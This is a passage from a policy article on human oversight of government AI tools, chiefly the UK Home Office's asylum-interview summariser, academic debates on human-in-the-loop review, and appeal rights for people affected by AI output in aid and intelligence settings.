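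According to the opinion, there is no problem with how a caseworker weighs the evidence if they read the whole transcript and use the summary only as an aid. But if the summary replaces a full reading, the caseworker may issue a refusal without considering relevant evidence or based on a factual mistake.

A group campaigning against the tools commissioned the opinion, which isn't a court ruling. The barristers had to work from the limited public record. They found no clear guidance telling caseworkers to read everything, but the minister has since told Parliament that caseworkers must do so.

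The Home Office says the summary is only an aid. It told a freedom of information requester that it wouldn't inform applicants because the caseworker still has to review the full transcript. When an MP asked how applicants learn about AI and what happens when it makes errors, Norris replied that the department doesn't give applicants details of its processes or tools, and pointed to existing quality checks and staff feedback.

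This answer would be convincing if the Home Office could show that faulty summaries don't influence decisions. Its pilot compared decisions made with and without the tool and reported no effect, but the barristers consider that test inadequate, and specialists had already removed the faulty summaries. Disclosure would also take little effort. An applicant who already receives the transcript and the recording could also receive a short summary and a few days to object.

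Norris said that the Home Office had assessed the tools' effects on equality and data protection before the pilots, and would publish the equality assessments once the summariser was fully operational. On 28 April 2026, one ministerial answer gave its operational date as the previous day, while another from Norris described it as not yet operational. In October, Open Rights Group reported that applicants still weren't being told and that the data protection assessments were public only in redacted form. EIN adds that testing of the policy search tool had stopped by August, which is hard to reconcile with a duty to keep monitoring it. The borders inspector has since asked the campaigners for more information, according to Bot Mutiny.

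An applicant can usually appeal a refusal to an independent tribunal, and a lawyer can compare the refusal letter with the transcript and the recording. If the letter contains a fact that appears in neither, or does not address a central part of the claim, the lawyer has reason to ask for the AI summary. But applicants without a good lawyer are unlikely to request the summary, because nobody has told them it exists.

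### Can human oversight make things worse?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, examined 41 such policies and found that people generally can't do what the policies expect of them. He argues that requiring human oversight therefore makes a flawed tool look acceptable and moves blame from the officials who chose it to the front-line staff who failed to correct it. Green would make agencies show, before they adopt a tool, that it suits the decision and that evidence supports the planned oversight. The public would then have a say in whether to approve the tool.

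The Home Office debate fits this criticism quite well. Norris told Parliament that designers followed the "human in the loop" principle, so caseworkers can't use the summariser to decide a claim. That describes who decides, but gives no evidence that caseworkers catch the tool's mistakes.

One reply is that human reviewers do more than catch errors. Crootof, Kaminski and Price argue in *Humans in the Loop* (2023) that a person may also be there to explain a decision, answer for it or treat the applicant with dignity. A caseworker who misses half the errors in summaries may still do those things well. But the law then needs to specify which job the reviewer is there to do, because treating an applicant with dignity doesn't restore a warning missing from their file.

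Johann Laux offers another reply in *Institutionalised Distrust and Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). Courts and parliaments also depend on fallible people, and democracies limit the damage they can do by requiring reasons, sharing decisions and restricting mandates. Laux would apply similar principles to the people who oversee AI. This is a good answer to the claim that oversight is hopeless, but it doesn't support merely promising a human in the loop. Green also wants institutions to take more of the responsibility. For an agency, the disagreement between Laux and Green matters less than their shared view that agencies should plan for reviewers to fail.

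Vinck and Pham set four conditions for review that protects people. The Home Office summariser meets them only in part.

| Condition | Home Office summariser |
|---|---|
| Authority to intervene | Caseworkers take the decision and can disregard the summary |
| Understanding of the system's limits | A minister cited a general "AI for all" course without giving its content or length, according to Alsherif and Deen |
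| Access to inputs and outputs | Caseworkers can see the transcript and the summary; applicants get only the transcript and recording |
| An accessible appeal | Applicants can appeal a refusal but don't learn that AI summarised their interview |

The fourth condition matters because it doesn't depend on the reviewer noticing anything. In most cases, Vinck and Pham would not use an AI system that can't meet these conditions. They also oppose using AI output to decide who gets aid unless people have a meaningful way to appeal and a human has clear authority to reverse the result.

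Aid recipients often have less recourse than asylum applicants. UN agencies generally have immunity from national courts, so a refugee may have only the agency's own complaints desk. For an appeal to be accessible, people need to be able to make it orally, in their own language, to someone who didn't make the original decision. Continuing the aid until that person answers would also help, because a family without food can't wait a month for a corrected file.

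### People named in intelligence files

Someone named in an intelligence file usually doesn't know it exists. The labels required by the American directive on AI output are for the readers of an assessment, not the people it describes. The EU's AI Act excludes systems used exclusively for national security. Britain's 2025 Act has a separate, weaker test for the intelligence services, under which a decision isn't entirely automated if a human had "an opportunity" to accept, reject or influence it. An officer who could reject a name but never rejects one would apparently satisfy that test.

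In Britain, people can complain to the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which can examine secret material. If it doesn't uphold the complaint, it normally says only that it has made no determination in the person's favour. That can mean either that no file exists or that the agency acted lawfully, so the person still doesn't know whether there is a record to correct.

Some British immigration cases use special advocates, security-cleared lawyers who can see the secret evidence and challenge it on behalf of the person involved. Once they have seen it, they generally can't discuss it with that person without permission. This makes translation errors very hard to expose. If software mistranslates a nickname as the name of a militia, the quickest way to find out is to ask the speaker what it meant, which the advocate usually can't do. The advocate should at least receive the original recording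 and help from an independent translator, as well as the AI's version.

Secrecy can hide simple mistakes for years. In 2004 an FBI agent ticked the wrong boxes on a form and put Rahinah Ibrahim, a Malaysian doctoral student at Stanford, on the US no-fly list. The government fought the resulting lawsuit, partly by claiming that the information was secret, and a judge ordered it to correct its records in 2014.
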